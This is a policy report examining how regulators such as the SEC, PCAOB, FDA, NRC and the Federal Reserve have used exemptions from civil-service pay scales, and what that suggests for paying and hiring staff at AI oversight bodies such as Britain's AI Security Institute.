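When training takes two years, even a modest fall in turnover from higher pay gives a regulator a larger share of trained staff. Suppose that an agency's size is constant and everyone is equally likely to leave. The share of staff who have been there for less than two years is about 28 per cent if annual turnover is 15 per cent, and about 14 per cent if turnover is 7.5 per cent. The SEC's real shares would be higher, because new recruits leave sooner than others and because it was adding hundreds of posts.

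### Does higher pay produce better regulators?

Turnover figures count the people who stay. They do not measure how good those people are, or whether they work harder for more money.

Philippon and Reshef (2012) studied pay in US finance from 1909 to 2006. They found that finance workers earned about the same as others with similar education until 1990, but 50 per cent more by 2006, and that the premium for top executives reached 250 per cent. They suggest that regulators could not compete for skilled people at those wages, which might help explain failures of supervision. They infer this from private pay, not from any measure of the quality of regulators' staff, so their data show the obstacle to hiring clearly but not how much harm it did.

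Higher pay might also attract applicants with a low M, who would give up little pay for the mission. The overseer could then end up with capable staff who are indifferent to its purpose and leave as soon as they get a better offer.

Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) tested the effect of higher starting pay in Mexico. A government programme recruiting staff for poor municipalities advertised 5,000 pesos a month at some randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 at the rest. Applicants then took tests of intelligence, personality and motivation. The higher salary attracted more able applicants, who were no less inclined towards public service. It also made people more likely to accept an offer. A 1 per cent rise in pay increased the supply of willing recruits by about 2 per cent. Kalmenovitz (2019) cites the study in *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* as evidence that starting salaries matter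 in the public sector.

Deserranno (2019) found the opposite effect on motivation in Uganda. She varied how much potential applicants expected to earn in a new job as village health promoters. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants, but also led people to think the job did less for the community, which discouraged the most public-spirited from applying. Public-spirited recruits stayed longer and performed better.

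The two results are compatible. In Uganda nobody knew what the new job was like, so people judged it by the pay, and a high figure lowered M itself. An engineer at a frontier lab considering a job at an AI overseer can ask former colleagues about the work. She would also be taking a pay cut at almost any salary a legislature would approve, so the offer could hardly look like a way to get rich. The Mexican result therefore seems the better guide. However, both experiments concerned jobs very different from testing AI models, and neither involved a private employer paying several times as much.

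In his own study, Kalmenovitz examined whether pay changes what regulators do after they are hired. He used freedom-of-information requests to obtain the salary and rank of all 1,914 SEC enforcement attorneys from 2002 to 2017, and matched the attorneys by name to 3,178 civil cases. For each attorney, he calculated the expected pay rise on promotion as a share of current salary. It averaged 23 per cent, compared with 349 per cent for company chief executives.

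Attorneys with more to gain from promotion brought more cases. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the expected pay rise increased the chance of bringing a case by 11 percentage points. The cases were also more likely to involve many defendants or parallel criminal charges, so the attorneys were not just filing easy ones. *Incentivizing Financial Regulators* (2022), a Drexel University LeBow College of Business summary of the published version, reports that attorneys who had filed a case had a 58.1 per cent chance of promotion, against 46.4 per cent for those who had not.

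Ambitious attorneys might end up in posts with bigger rewards, which could explain the result. Kalmenovitz partly addressed this by comparing attorneys in the same office, grade and year, and then used a quirk of the 2002 pay reform. When the SEC moved its staff to the new scale, it rounded each salary up to the nearest step, so two attorneys on almost the same pay could get quite different raises for reasons unrelated to their ability.

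An attorney earning $150,000 would get a 23 per cent raise if promoted to a grade that pays $184,500. If rounding lifts her current salary to $153,000, that raise falls to 20.6 per cent. Kalmenovitz found that attorneys whose raise from promotion shrank in this way brought fewer cases. The test covers a small group, but it is the most convincing part of the study because the rounding was close to random.

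His result supports the freedom to design a pay scale more than it supports high pay itself. If an overseer raised every salary by 40 per cent, the gain from promotion as a share of salary would stay the same, and this particular effect would be zero. A raise unconnected to promotion could even reduce effort slightly, as the rounding did. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz describe how nine exempt financial regulators used their freedom over pay between 1981 and 2006 to replace largely automatic step increases with merit raises and wider pay bands. An AI overseer would find it difficult to choose what to reward. The SEC can count cases, but a tester who finds nothing wrong with a model may have done excellent work or very little.

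### Homeland security: 21 recruits against a goal of 150

The financial regulators used their powers, but the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took about seven years to start using its own. Congress authorised a separate personnel system for the department's cyber security specialists in 2014, and DHS launched it as the Cybersecurity Talent Management System in November 2021. Most salaries were capped at the Vice President's, then $255,800, though a few could reach $332,100. The system also replaced formal qualifications with aptitude tests.

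DHS wanted to hire 150 people through its new cyber talent management system in the first fiscal year. With a month left, it had hired four, according to Defense One's *Almost No One Has Been Hired Through DHS' Much-Hyped Cyber Talent Program* (2022). It finished the year with 21 hires and had made about 80 in total by April 2023, according to Nextgov's *DHS cyber talent management system boasts just 80 hires* (2023). Over the same period, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that defends civilian networks, hired 516 people in a single year, mostly by other routes. So the department could recruit cyber security staff, but the new system was slow to hire them.

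ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* gives a later count of 345 offers and 189 employees, and reports that the first recruit took six months to hire. Some of the other offers may still have been pending, but a process that long gives people time to take another job. According to FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*, the department's inspector general later found that the system had hired several hundred people, when its original goal was thousands. The inspector general blamed inconsistent hiring practices across the department, a complex security clearance process and pay that was still below the private sector's.

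CISA also received more than $138 million between 2020 and 2024 for a separate scheme of retention bonuses, meant to keep staff with specialised cyber security skills. The inspector general found that it had paid bonuses to people without such skills, kept poor records and made $1.4 million in back payments that the rules did not permit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Wasted Federal Funds for Staffing, Watchdog Finds* (2025). An exempt overseer could fail in the same way, by spreading its extra money over everyone instead of spending it on the few people a lab is trying to hire.

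### The drug regulator: a $400,000 ceiling

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the highest pay ceiling of these technical agencies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 lets the FDA commissioner set salaries for scientific, technical and professional staff as high as the President's, according to the U.S. Code's *Hiring authority for scientific, technical, and professional personnel*. The President's salary is $400,000, which is more than the Federal Reserve Board offers its division heads.

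The FDA asked for the power because it could not find enough specialists in fields such as biostatistics, genetics and health informatics. It told Congress that it had "a difficult time competing with private-sector salaries", according to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. Yet Citeline's *US FDA's Hiring* reports that the agency began by using the new pay system for supervisors and executives. It later extended the system to technical staff. It had made about 80 appointments by the time of Citeline's *US FDA Expands 'Cures' Hiring Authority To Fill Variety Of Open Positions*, which still described the office that reviews new drugs as "very understaffed". That count is hard to judge without a target, but it is small for an agency that employs many thousands. A later GAO review was more favourable, finding that the FDA had used the Act in its three centres for medical products to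 hire faster and pay more than ordinary federal rules allow.

The same Act allowed the FDA's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, to employ up to 2,000 scientists in a special corps, instead of 500, also with salaries of up to $400,000. According to GAO's *Biomedical Research* (2020), the department had not used the new power by May 2020, more than three years after the Act passed. It was still preparing guidance in discussion with its agencies. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in drug and device regulation, pointed out that the FDA's own authority was separate.

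One law granted both powers with the same pay ceiling, but the agency that held its power directly got started sooner. A department has to agree on rules with all its parts before any of them can make an offer. This is a reason for a statute creating an AI overseer to give the power over pay to the head of the overseer rather than to the minister or secretary above.

### The nuclear regulator: new powers while staff leave

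The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has long hired outside the competitive civil service. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the NRC asked the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) for "direct hire authority", which lets ordinary agencies skip some hiring rules to fill posts faster. OPM refused because the NRC's posts were already exempt from those rules. The NRC then wrote its own version of the authority and included the same restrictions. In 2023, its inspector general found that staff and managers were unsure which laws and policies applied to the agency.

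The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC's chairman clearer powers to appoint "exceptionally well-qualified individuals" directly, and to set pay for certain posts without regard to the General Schedule, according to the U.S. Code. The law limits how many such people can serve at once and requires the NRC to report every year on its hiring, vacancies, pay and number of these appointments. By December 2025 the NRC had included the hiring and pay data in its budget request and sent Congress a report on the new pay authority, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that supports nuclear power. These steps do not show whether the Act has led any good engineers to join the NRC.

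Meanwhile the NRC has shrunk, losing 400 expert staff since January 2025, according to *Menendez Applauds Advancement of Bill Strengthening Nuclear Safety and Safeguarding Communities*, from the Office of Rep. Menendez. A congressman promoting a bill has reason to stress the losses, but a fall of that size would outweigh what a new hiring power could add in its first two years.

His bill would let the chairman pay career senior staff up to 110 per cent of the Senior Executive Service maximum. It was in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *NRC Staff Pay Alignment Act* (2026). If the current maximum is $228,000, the same as for senior scientists, the bill would raise the limit to $250,800. Even after the ADVANCE Act, the NRC's most senior staff could not earn what the Federal Reserve Board offers a specialist, and the bill's limit would still be about $25,000 below that offer.

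### Why agencies leave the power unused

Procedure was the main obstacle at DHS and the health department. A new pay system needs grades, rules for placing people in them, training for managers and usually a published regulation. DHS took seven years over this, though it was not obviously weak at planning. In January 2025, GAO checked five departments against 15 recommended practices for planning a cyber security workforce, and found that DHS followed 14 in full and no other department followed more than five. Even with careful workforce planning, an agency can take half a year to hire one person.

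Congress passed the SEC's pay parity law in January 2002 without an appropriation to fund it. In February the SEC's chairman warned the Senate that failing to fund parity could bring "even greater employee losses", because staff now expected the raise. One experienced lawyer on a fellowship had already said he would leave over the delay. Authority to raise pay can therefore worsen staff losses if Congress does not fund it. The SEC started parity in May only by redirecting $24.8 million left over from the year before. Other regulators had the same constraint. The one that oversaw the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dropped a new retirement plan that its own pay consultant had recommended, partly because its budget depended on yearly appropriations.

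Managers are also wary of paying colleagues very differently. There is less direct evidence for this, because few agencies give it as a reason, but their conduct is consistent with it. The CFTC raised pay in small steps, partly to allow time for "employee input and acceptance". In 2005, under an agreement with its union, the SEC gave all its staff a 2.1 per cent rise, including the few whose work it had rated unacceptable. By 2006 the average SEC attorney earned 98 per cent of the maximum in the pay range, which left almost no room to pay the best attorneys more. CISA's loosely targeted bonuses seem to reflect the same reluctance.

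This caution would hurt an AI overseer more than it hurt the SEC. The cheapest way to use an exemption is to pay a few specialists several times what their colleagues earn, and public managers tend to avoid such large pay gaps. A statute could reserve a fixed number of posts for these salaries, so that managers would not have to defend each one as an exception. The NRC's law has a somewhat similar limit on "exceptionally well-qualified" appointments, although Congress wrote it as a maximum.

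### How their pay gaps compare with the one in AI

The SEC's reform was small compared with the gap between government and frontier-lab pay. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act authorised $102.7 million for pay parity, or about $32,000 for each of the 3,208 people the SEC employed in September 2003. That is somewhat under $60,000 in today's money. Even at the Federal Reserve Board's salaries, a new PhD with a typical frontier-lab offer would give up almost $150,000 a year, and a senior engineer would give up $286,100.

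The comparison is less discouraging when expressed as ratios. Private finance paid roughly twice as much as its regulators did, and more than that at the top, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Impact of Income Disparity on Financial Regulation* (2014). The SEC had had pay parity for over a decade by then, so this gap remained even with an exemption. It should be compared with the ratio of lab pay to what an exempt AI overseer could offer, which the table gives for the Federal Reserve Board's maximum salaries and for the FDA's $400,000 ceiling.

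| Career stage | Lab pay | Ratio at the Board's maximum | Ratio at the FDA's ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD | $390,000 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Senior engineer | $562,500 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Lead engineer | $746,400 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Senior researcher | $976,000 or more | 2.8 | 2.4 |

On these numbers, an overseer with the Board's pay could recruit new PhDs and senior engineers on terms no worse than the SEC's. That is a low bar, because the same CLS Blue Sky Blog article describes the SEC as in a staffing crisis and blames mainly its pay. If a senior engineer cost Anthropic's average of $1.28 million per employee, that would be 4.6 times the Board's maximum pay and 3.2 times the FDA's ceiling, well above the two-to-one gap in finance.

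The FDA's ceiling is the better model for an AI overseer because it would match a lab's usual offer to a new PhD and Congress has already accepted it for one regulator. A hundred specialists paid $400,000 each would cost $55.6 million a year with overhead. CAISI's current $15 million would pay for 26 of them.

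## Can high regulator salaries survive political attack?

The five board members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies, were among the best-paid regulators in Washington. The budget for 2026 cut their salaries by about half, but most of the PCAOB's ordinary staff took no pay cut. In June 2025, Senate Republicans had tried and failed to cut the pay of Federal Reserve staff. That cut would have required a new law, whereas the cut to PCAOB board members' pay required only a budget decision.

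### A private corporation with public powers

Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Until then, auditors had largely supervised themselves through the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and similar bodies. Congress wanted a supervisor independent of the profession, but most people who understood audits well enough to inspect them worked for audit firms. It made the PCAOB a private non-profit corporation, whose members and staff are not government employees and so fall outside the General Schedule.

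In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), a challenge to the PCAOB's constitutionality, the Supreme Court observed that the PCAOB's private status let it recruit from the private sector by paying far more than the standard government scale. The Court gave the chair's salary as $673,000 and the other members' as $547,000.

The Act also requires staff salaries to be "comparable to private sector self-regulatory, accounting, technical, supervisory, or other staff", as the PCAOB quoted it to the SEC in McDonough (2005). The 1989 rule for bank regulators compares their pay only with one another's, but this one refers directly to private employers. It is probably the closest US law comes to a rule that would tie an AI overseer's pay to that of the labs. However, it doesn't cover board members, and the SEC oversees how the PCAOB applies it.

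In 2004, the average salary of the PCAOB's professional staff was $168,180. The PCAOB's 2026 budget includes $272.9 million for personnel, according to *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* (Soyoung Ho, 2025). That is about $325,000 per employee, presumably including benefits, or a quarter of what Anthropic spends per employee.

The money comes from an "accounting support fee". Each year the PCAOB's board adopts a budget, which the SEC must approve. The PCAOB then collects the fee from listed companies in proportion to their market value, and from broker-dealers (firms that trade securities) in proportion to their capital. The audit firms it inspects do not pay this fee. In 2026 companies owe $280.3 million and broker-dealers owe $25.7 million. US shares are worth about $67 trillion, so a company worth $1 billion pays roughly $4,200.

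Congress does not vote on the PCAOB's budget, but federal budget law still affects it. *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (Soyoung Ho, 2026) reports that the White House budget office applies the automatic spending cuts of the Budget Control Act of 2011 to the PCAOB. For 2026 the cut is 5.7 per cent, or $20.6 million. This does little harm, because the PCAOB can use the $22.8 million it had to hold back in 2025.

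### The dispute over the board's salaries

Paul Atkins, then an SEC commissioner, voted against the PCAOB's 2008 budget because it gave board members a 3.3 per cent raise. In *Statement at Open Meeting to Consider PCAOB's Proposed 2008 Budget*, Atkins (2007) compared the PCAOB chair's $633,450 salary with the President's $400,000, the Federal Reserve chairman's $187,000 and an average of $258,000 for the chief executives of large non-profits. He added that the PCAOB chair earned more than all the sitting SEC commissioners combined. The SEC approved the budget anyway, by three votes to one, according to Accountancy Age's *PCAOB budget increase boosts board’s salaries*.

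Atkins also made a legal argument, which mattered more in the long run. Some at the PCAOB held that it would lose its independence if the SEC could set its members' salaries. Atkins pointed out that the PCAOB could hardly claim independence from the SEC over pay while telling judges that the SEC controlled it. In the case that later reached the Supreme Court, opponents said that the President had too little control over the PCAOB, and the PCAOB's lawyers had replied that the SEC's control was "plenary" and "pervasive".

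In 2010, the Court weakened the board's position further by striking down the rule that the SEC could remove members only for good cause. The SEC can now dismiss them at will. Daniel Goelzer, a founding member of the board, describes the consequences in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts* (Soyoung Ho, 2026). The board's salaries originally matched those of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body of technical experts that writes US accounting rules. After the ruling, it became customary to replace the PCAOB's members whenever political control of the SEC changed. Members who change with administrations look more like political appointees than technical experts, and Goelzer thinks this made it easier to justify paying them like political appointees.

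Board pay last rose in 2009. US prices have risen by about half since then, so inflation had cut the salaries' real value by about a third before anyone voted to reduce them.

In 2025 the House version of President Trump's tax and spending bill would have folded the PCAOB into the SEC, and so would the Senate Banking Committee's text, according to Roll Call's *Senate Banking would zero out CFPB funding in reconciliation* (2025). The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, blocked the plan in June on procedural grounds. In July Atkins, by then the SEC's chair, said he expected the agency to consider board members' pay when it reviewed the next budget.

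The PCAOB responded in October by offering to cut its members' pay by 20 per cent, according to CFO Brew (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. That was not enough, and on 19 December the board voted unanimously to cut the chair's pay by 52 per cent and the other members' pay by 42 per cent. The SEC approved the cuts on 22 January 2026. The table shows the salaries at each stage, with those for the October offer calculated by applying the 20 per cent cut to the old salaries.

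| Period | Chair | Each other member |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $633,450 | $515,000 |
| 2008 | $654,353 | about $532,000 |
| 2009–2025 | $672,676 | $546,891 |
| Offer of October 2025 | about $538,000 | about $438,000 |
| 2026 | about $323,000 | about $317,000 |

Most of the members who voted for the cuts had little to lose from them. The SEC had already invited applications for all five seats, and on 30 January it named four new members, keeping only George Botic, the acting chair.

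The salary cuts save about $1.3 million a year, or 3 per cent of the total reduction in the PCAOB's budget, so they make little difference to the companies that pay the fee. Atkins (2026), in *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called the budget an "initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" and justified the salary cuts as bringing board pay closer to "the ethos of public service". Jenkins (2026), in *PCAOB Budget*, includes a longer version of the second quotation.

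### What happened to the staff

The PCAOB's total budget for 2026 is $362.1 million, down 9.4 per cent. The support fee fell further, by 18.4 per cent to $306.0 million, probably because the PCAOB had unspent money to draw on. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the Board’s 2026 Budget*, Botic expected the workforce to shrink from 864 to 817 by the end of 2026. The highest-paid staff also took salary cuts. The budget also funds a review of the PCAOB's pay strategy and structure by outside consultants, so further changes may follow.

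These losses are much smaller than those at the SEC itself. Soyoung Ho reports that the SEC had lost 15 per cent of its staff since early 2025, and some divisions had lost 40 per cent, partly through the Trump administration's buyouts and job cuts. The PCAOB planned to reduce its staff by just over 5 per cent. The SEC also has a pay-scale exemption, but its staff are federal employees, and the exemption did not protect their jobs.

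The PCAOB continued to shrink and reorganise during 2026. In June its chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, announced that she would leave after more than 17 years (Bramwell 2026, *PCAOB Chief Auditor to Step Down*). In August the PCAOB was planning to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November the board adopted a $350 million budget for 2027, which still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). That would be 3 per cent below the 2026 budget and 12 per cent below the 2025 budget.

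The pay cuts can't be blamed for all of this. Vanich may have had other reasons to leave after 17 years, and the new leaders want a smaller, less aggressive regulator regardless of what it pays. Francine McKenna, who teaches accounting at Montclair State University, predicted in CFO Dive that the smaller budget would mainly constrain enforcement. The PCAOB similarly promised in its *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* to concentrate enforcement on significant violations.

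Goelzer worries more about senior staff salaries than board salaries. He expects lower pay to raise the traditionally low turnover among senior staff "in the long run". But he also sees a drawback to low turnover, which leaves few openings for people with more current expertise. That drawback would matter more at an AI overseer, since AI changes much faster than auditing.

### Were the leaders overpaid?

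Atkins's comparison of PCAOB pay with that of other public officials still looks striking. In 2025 the board's chair earned 2.7 times as much as a cabinet secretary, and the new chair earns about a quarter more than a cabinet secretary does.

Defenders think he chose the wrong comparison. In a statement published by the PCAOB, Kara Stein, a board member until the change of leadership, compared its work with that of the FASB, the regional Federal Reserve Banks and FINRA, the private body that supervises US brokers. She argued that all of them pay enough to secure professional staff and leaders. Goelzer pointed out that an experienced audit partner is likely to earn more in private practice than as a board member.

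The dispute therefore depends on what kind of job a board member does. Atkins noted that the Act limits the board to two certified accountants and requires of all members only integrity, reputation and some understanding of financial reporting. Other prominent public servants are a fair comparison if that describes the job, but the FASB is a better one if members are expert chief inspectors. Atkins has the stronger case under the Act, because Congress considered bills that would have matched board members' pay to that of similar private jobs but left that requirement out of the final law.

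He also said in 2007 that the SEC had no difficulty finding good candidates. The 2026 appointments partly support this, since the SEC filled every seat at roughly half the old pay. But none of the four appointees gave up a current partner's income. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of the audit firm EY, and the other three came from government posts or the PCAOB's own staff. Logothetis's appointment is therefore weak evidence about whether a mid-career partner would take the job.

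Hagy (2026) reports in *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman* that Hauptman, the last of the four, took his seat in August, six months after the others. He already chaired another federal regulator, so the delay may have had nothing to do with pay.

Critics also object that the people who pay the fee have no say in it. Piwowar, then an SEC commissioner, called the fee a tax that a non-profit corporation imposes in *Statement at Open Meeting on 2016 PCAOB Budget* (2016). Like Atkins before him, he voted against the budget. Atkins still says the fee "functions as a tax", according to King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026).

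Stein answered that the cost is trivial for investors, since the whole budget comes to about $5 for every $1 million of shares. This is a good reply to critics who call the fee a burden, but it doesn't address whether the PCAOB is disciplined with money. Board member Christina Ho complained in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* that the budget had grown by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, although the PCAOB had spent on average over 7 per cent less than its budget since 2018. When a regulator regularly asks for more than it spends, critics can more easily call its salaries wasteful too.

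The argument from "the ethos of public service" is weaker. Goelzer agreed that lower pay would usefully discourage applicants who mainly want the money, but warned that it would also keep out some who sincerely want to serve but cannot afford to. In the Mexican experiment, higher pay also did not attract less public-spirited applicants.

Independence is harder to judge, because defenders use the word in two senses. Well-paid staff may depend less on future jobs with the firms they supervise, although good salaries did not stop PCAOB staff from leaking inspection plans to the audit firm KPMG. Defenders also worry, as central banks do, that whoever controls a regulator's pay can punish it for unwelcome work. Atkins is a poor example, because he had objected to the salaries since 2007 and praised the board's work while doing so, but a future SEC chairman with worse motives would have the same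 power.

### Does higher pay produce better inspections?

Board members argued about pay and staffing in their budget statements but cited no study linking salaries to inspection quality. They did argue over the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which inspectors find a serious failing.

In 2023 Erica Williams, then chair of the PCAOB, described results in which that rate reached about 40 per cent. Peirce (2023), a statement by an SEC commissioner titled *Twenty Years, Forty %?*, called this "troubling" given a budget of $385 million and twenty years of inspections. Williams instead used the rising rate to justify hiring more staff. The rate then fell in preliminary results for 2024 and 2025. Christina Ho, a board member, asked why a falling rate should not justify a smaller budget if a rising one had justified a larger one. In the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026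 Budget*, Anthony Thompson, another board member, took the fall as evidence of the staff's success.

All four readings are possible because the rate depends on both the auditors and the inspectors. Better inspectors find more failings, which raises the rate. If audit firms then improve their work, the rate falls. The rate also changes when inspectors choose riskier audits. Nobody can tell from the rate alone whether the PCAOB is doing its job well, let alone whether its salaries help.

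Board members' salaries did not change from 2009 to 2025, while the deficiency rate rose and fell, so changes in their pay do not seem to explain the changes in the rate. The level of their pay may still have mattered, since lower salaries might have attracted worse leaders throughout.

Recruitment provides better evidence about inspectors. The PCAOB hired 126 people and lost four in 2003, then hired 136 and lost 25 in 2004. It could pay private-sector rates from the start, but according to its *Statement on Approval of 2008 Budget* (2007), the inspections division and others that needed experienced accountants had missed their hiring goals in earlier years. The inspections division had almost caught up by the end of 2007 and now has more than 500 inspectors. Their pay probably helped the PCAOB build and keep that workforce, but building it took several years even without General Schedule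 pay limits.

Atkins objected to the salaries of the five people at the top, but even he accepted higher pay for technical staff. In 2007 he said that experienced people were hard to attract and keep, "which is why the budget before us today includes salaries comparable" to what they could earn elsewhere.

The changes of 2026 will not settle the question either. The PCAOB is cutting pay for some senior staff, reducing its workforce and shifting its inspections from individual audits towards the firms' own quality control systems, all at about the same time. If inspections get worse or better, it will be very hard to tell which change was responsible.

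### The attempt on Federal Reserve pay

The Senate Banking Committee's June 2025 text also proposed moving Federal Reserve employees who did not work on monetary policy to a new, lower pay scale. The committee expected this to save $1.4 billion over ten years, according to Roll Call, almost twice the $771 million it expected from abolishing the PCAOB. The House bill did not include the Federal Reserve pay provision.

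Saving $140 million a year would require deep cuts. If the proposal covered only the Federal Reserve Board in Washington, that would be about a third of the Board's 2019 payroll, though the payroll has presumably grown since.

The proposal would have cut pay for bank supervisors, among others, but not for the people who work on interest rates. The independence argument applies mainly to the interest-rate staff, so bank supervisors have to rely on the recruitment argument, as an AI overseer's staff would.

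Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee argued in a fact sheet that the cut would push staff to leave and mean "fewer cops on the Wall Street beat". But the proposal failed on procedural grounds, not because of this argument. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes out of 100 that most other bills need to overcome a filibuster. In exchange, the Byrd rule restricts reconciliation bills to matters of revenue and spending.

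The parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, ruled that cutting Federal Reserve salaries and abolishing the PCAOB both fell outside those limits, according to Banking Dive. Bloomberg Law's *Cuts to Fed Salaries, CFPB Funds Blocked From Trump Tax Bill* (2025) also reports the ruling on salaries. Both measures would have saved money, but the process is for provisions aimed primarily at the budget, as American Banker's *Cuts to Fed staff pay, CFPB funds blocked from tax bill* explains. Congress can still pass either measure as an ordinary law if supporters find the votes.

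### What makes an exemption durable?

The most important difference between the two cases is who has to approve the money. The Federal Reserve Board sets its own charge on the Reserve Banks, so its critics needed Congress to act. The PCAOB needs the SEC to approve its budget every year, which takes the votes of three of the five commissioners. Atkins lost the vote on salaries in 2007 and won it in 2026 under the same Act. An AI overseer whose budget needs yearly approval from a minister or another agency could expect a review of its salaries after every change of government.

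An overseer could avoid the yearly vote on its funding if its statute set a levy by formula, but Congress can change formulas too. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which protects customers of financial firms, could draw up to 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses without asking Congress. The parliamentarian blocked a plan to cut that limit to zero, but the 2025 Act still lowered it to 6.5 per cent. The Byrd rule gave more protection to pay rules, which count as policy, than to the money behind them, so an overseer could keep its pay exemption and still lose half the funds it needs to use it.

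PCAOB board members' pay fell the furthest because it was the most visible. The PCAOB has always published their salaries, but it told Atkins in 2005 that it kept staff salaries private "for both competitive and privacy reasons". The published salaries drew almost all the criticism, although they made up less than 1 per cent of the budget. An AI overseer should probably copy the Federal Reserve instead and pay its leaders ordinary government salaries. Critics could still target staff pay, as the Senate proposal of 2025 did at the Federal Reserve, but they would lose their easiest comparison.

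Writing the specialists' pay standard into the statute would also help. When the PCAOB's budget provided for a review of staff pay, Stein could insist that the consultants follow the Act's rule on comparability, but board members had no such rule to invoke for their own pay.

The source of the fee affects which objections critics can raise. The PCAOB inspects audit firms but charges companies and, through them, investors. This lets Atkins present himself as defending investors against an expensive regulator. A levy on frontier labs would remove that argument, and the labs would struggle to argue that they couldn't afford it. The $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress proposes for CAISI is just over 1 per cent of what Anthropic alone now spends on its employees.

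But a levy on the labs would be more exposed to lobbying than the PCAOB's fee, which falls on a great many companies, few of which have much reason to lobby about it. A handful of labs would pay nearly all of an AI overseer's costs, and each would have a strong interest in how well the overseer was staffed. If the labs had to consent to the budget, or could press a friendly minister to trim it each year, they could weaken their own supervision without mentioning salaries.

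## What have public AI bodies done about pay and hiring?

None of the three main public AI bodies has a pay-scale exemption as broad as the Federal Reserve Board's. Britain has come closest by adding an allowance to civil-service salaries and relaxing its hiring rules for AISI. In the United States, CAISI's worst problems in 2026 were its small budget and its relations with the White House. The European Union's AI Office can investigate and fine the labs, but it must hire specialists on the EU's general pay scales.

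### Britain: an allowance on top of civil-service pay

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and its staff are civil servants. Its technical posts sit outside the government's standard pay framework for digital staff, and a technical talent allowance raises their pay well above an ordinary civil-service salary. AISI tells applicants that the allowance comes in their normal paychecks and that they can spend it however they like.

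The split between base salary and allowance matters more to the employer, because AISI pays pension contributions only on the base salary. When the base last rose at the top level, AISI cut the allowance by the same amount, so it seems to set the total package first and then use the allowance to make up the difference.

This freedom is narrower than the Board's and less secure. AISI has no statute of its own, so a later government could shrink or end the allowance without Parliament's approval. AISI's usual pay levels also stop at £145,000, perhaps because the Treasury for years required a minister's approval for most public salaries of £150,000 or more.

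The AI Security Institute (AISI) could afford to pay more. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. If it paid a hundred of them at the top level, their salaries and pension contributions would come to £16.7 million, about a quarter of its funding. Paying each of them another £100,000 would cost £10 million before payroll taxes. AISI would have to cut other spending, perhaps its research grants to outside teams. The top salary would then be £245,000, still far below the £360,000 minimum that the London start-up Jack & Jill pays its engineers.

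### Hiring without open competition

British departments must normally appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. Section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates their recruitment, make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI came to use this power.

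AISI approached the Commission in 2024 because the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. DSIT argued for an exception because the new team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal and needed AI skills that the rest of government did not have.

The Commission responded with a pilot of "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a limited number of people without open competition if the role and recruitment method meet conditions agreed in advance. The conditions include technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports on its use of the approvals, and the Commission monitors it. The Commission was satisfied with the early results, so it raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use and has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

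Class approvals probably help more with hiring people than with keeping them. The Commission describes exceptions as a way to obtain specialist skills "for a fixed period", so a recruit who wants a permanent post may still have to compete for one later. We cannot tell from published information how much of AISI's growth came through class approvals. The Commission publishes individual exceptions only at Pay Band 2 and above, roughly the level of a director in a government department, which leaves out most researchers. It says that AISI used the first approvals for a small number of people but gives no total.

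The obstacles to hiring go beyond pay and competition rules. An interview in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* lists rigid promotion structures, slow security clearance and name-blind recruitment, in which assessors do not see who the applicant is. Name-blind recruitment is meant to prevent bias, but in a field this small the best evidence about a candidate may be a well-known paper or piece of software with her name on it. Clearance rules can also prevent AISI from fully using expertise it has already hired, because a foreign expert without a long record of UK residence may be unable to explain a technical finding in a classified meeting.

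### Has the British approach worked?

AISI grew "from dozens to hundreds of staff" in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. AISI has recruited senior people from the labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind and had also worked at OpenAI.

The allowance probably helped recruit more junior staff, but it is unlikely to have decided the senior appointments, because even £145,000 is a small fraction of what OpenAI's London office spends on an average employee. Leung is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, a role with a kind of influence that a lab cannot offer. AISI has priority access to a public computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, which makes it a better place to do research than its salaries suggest.

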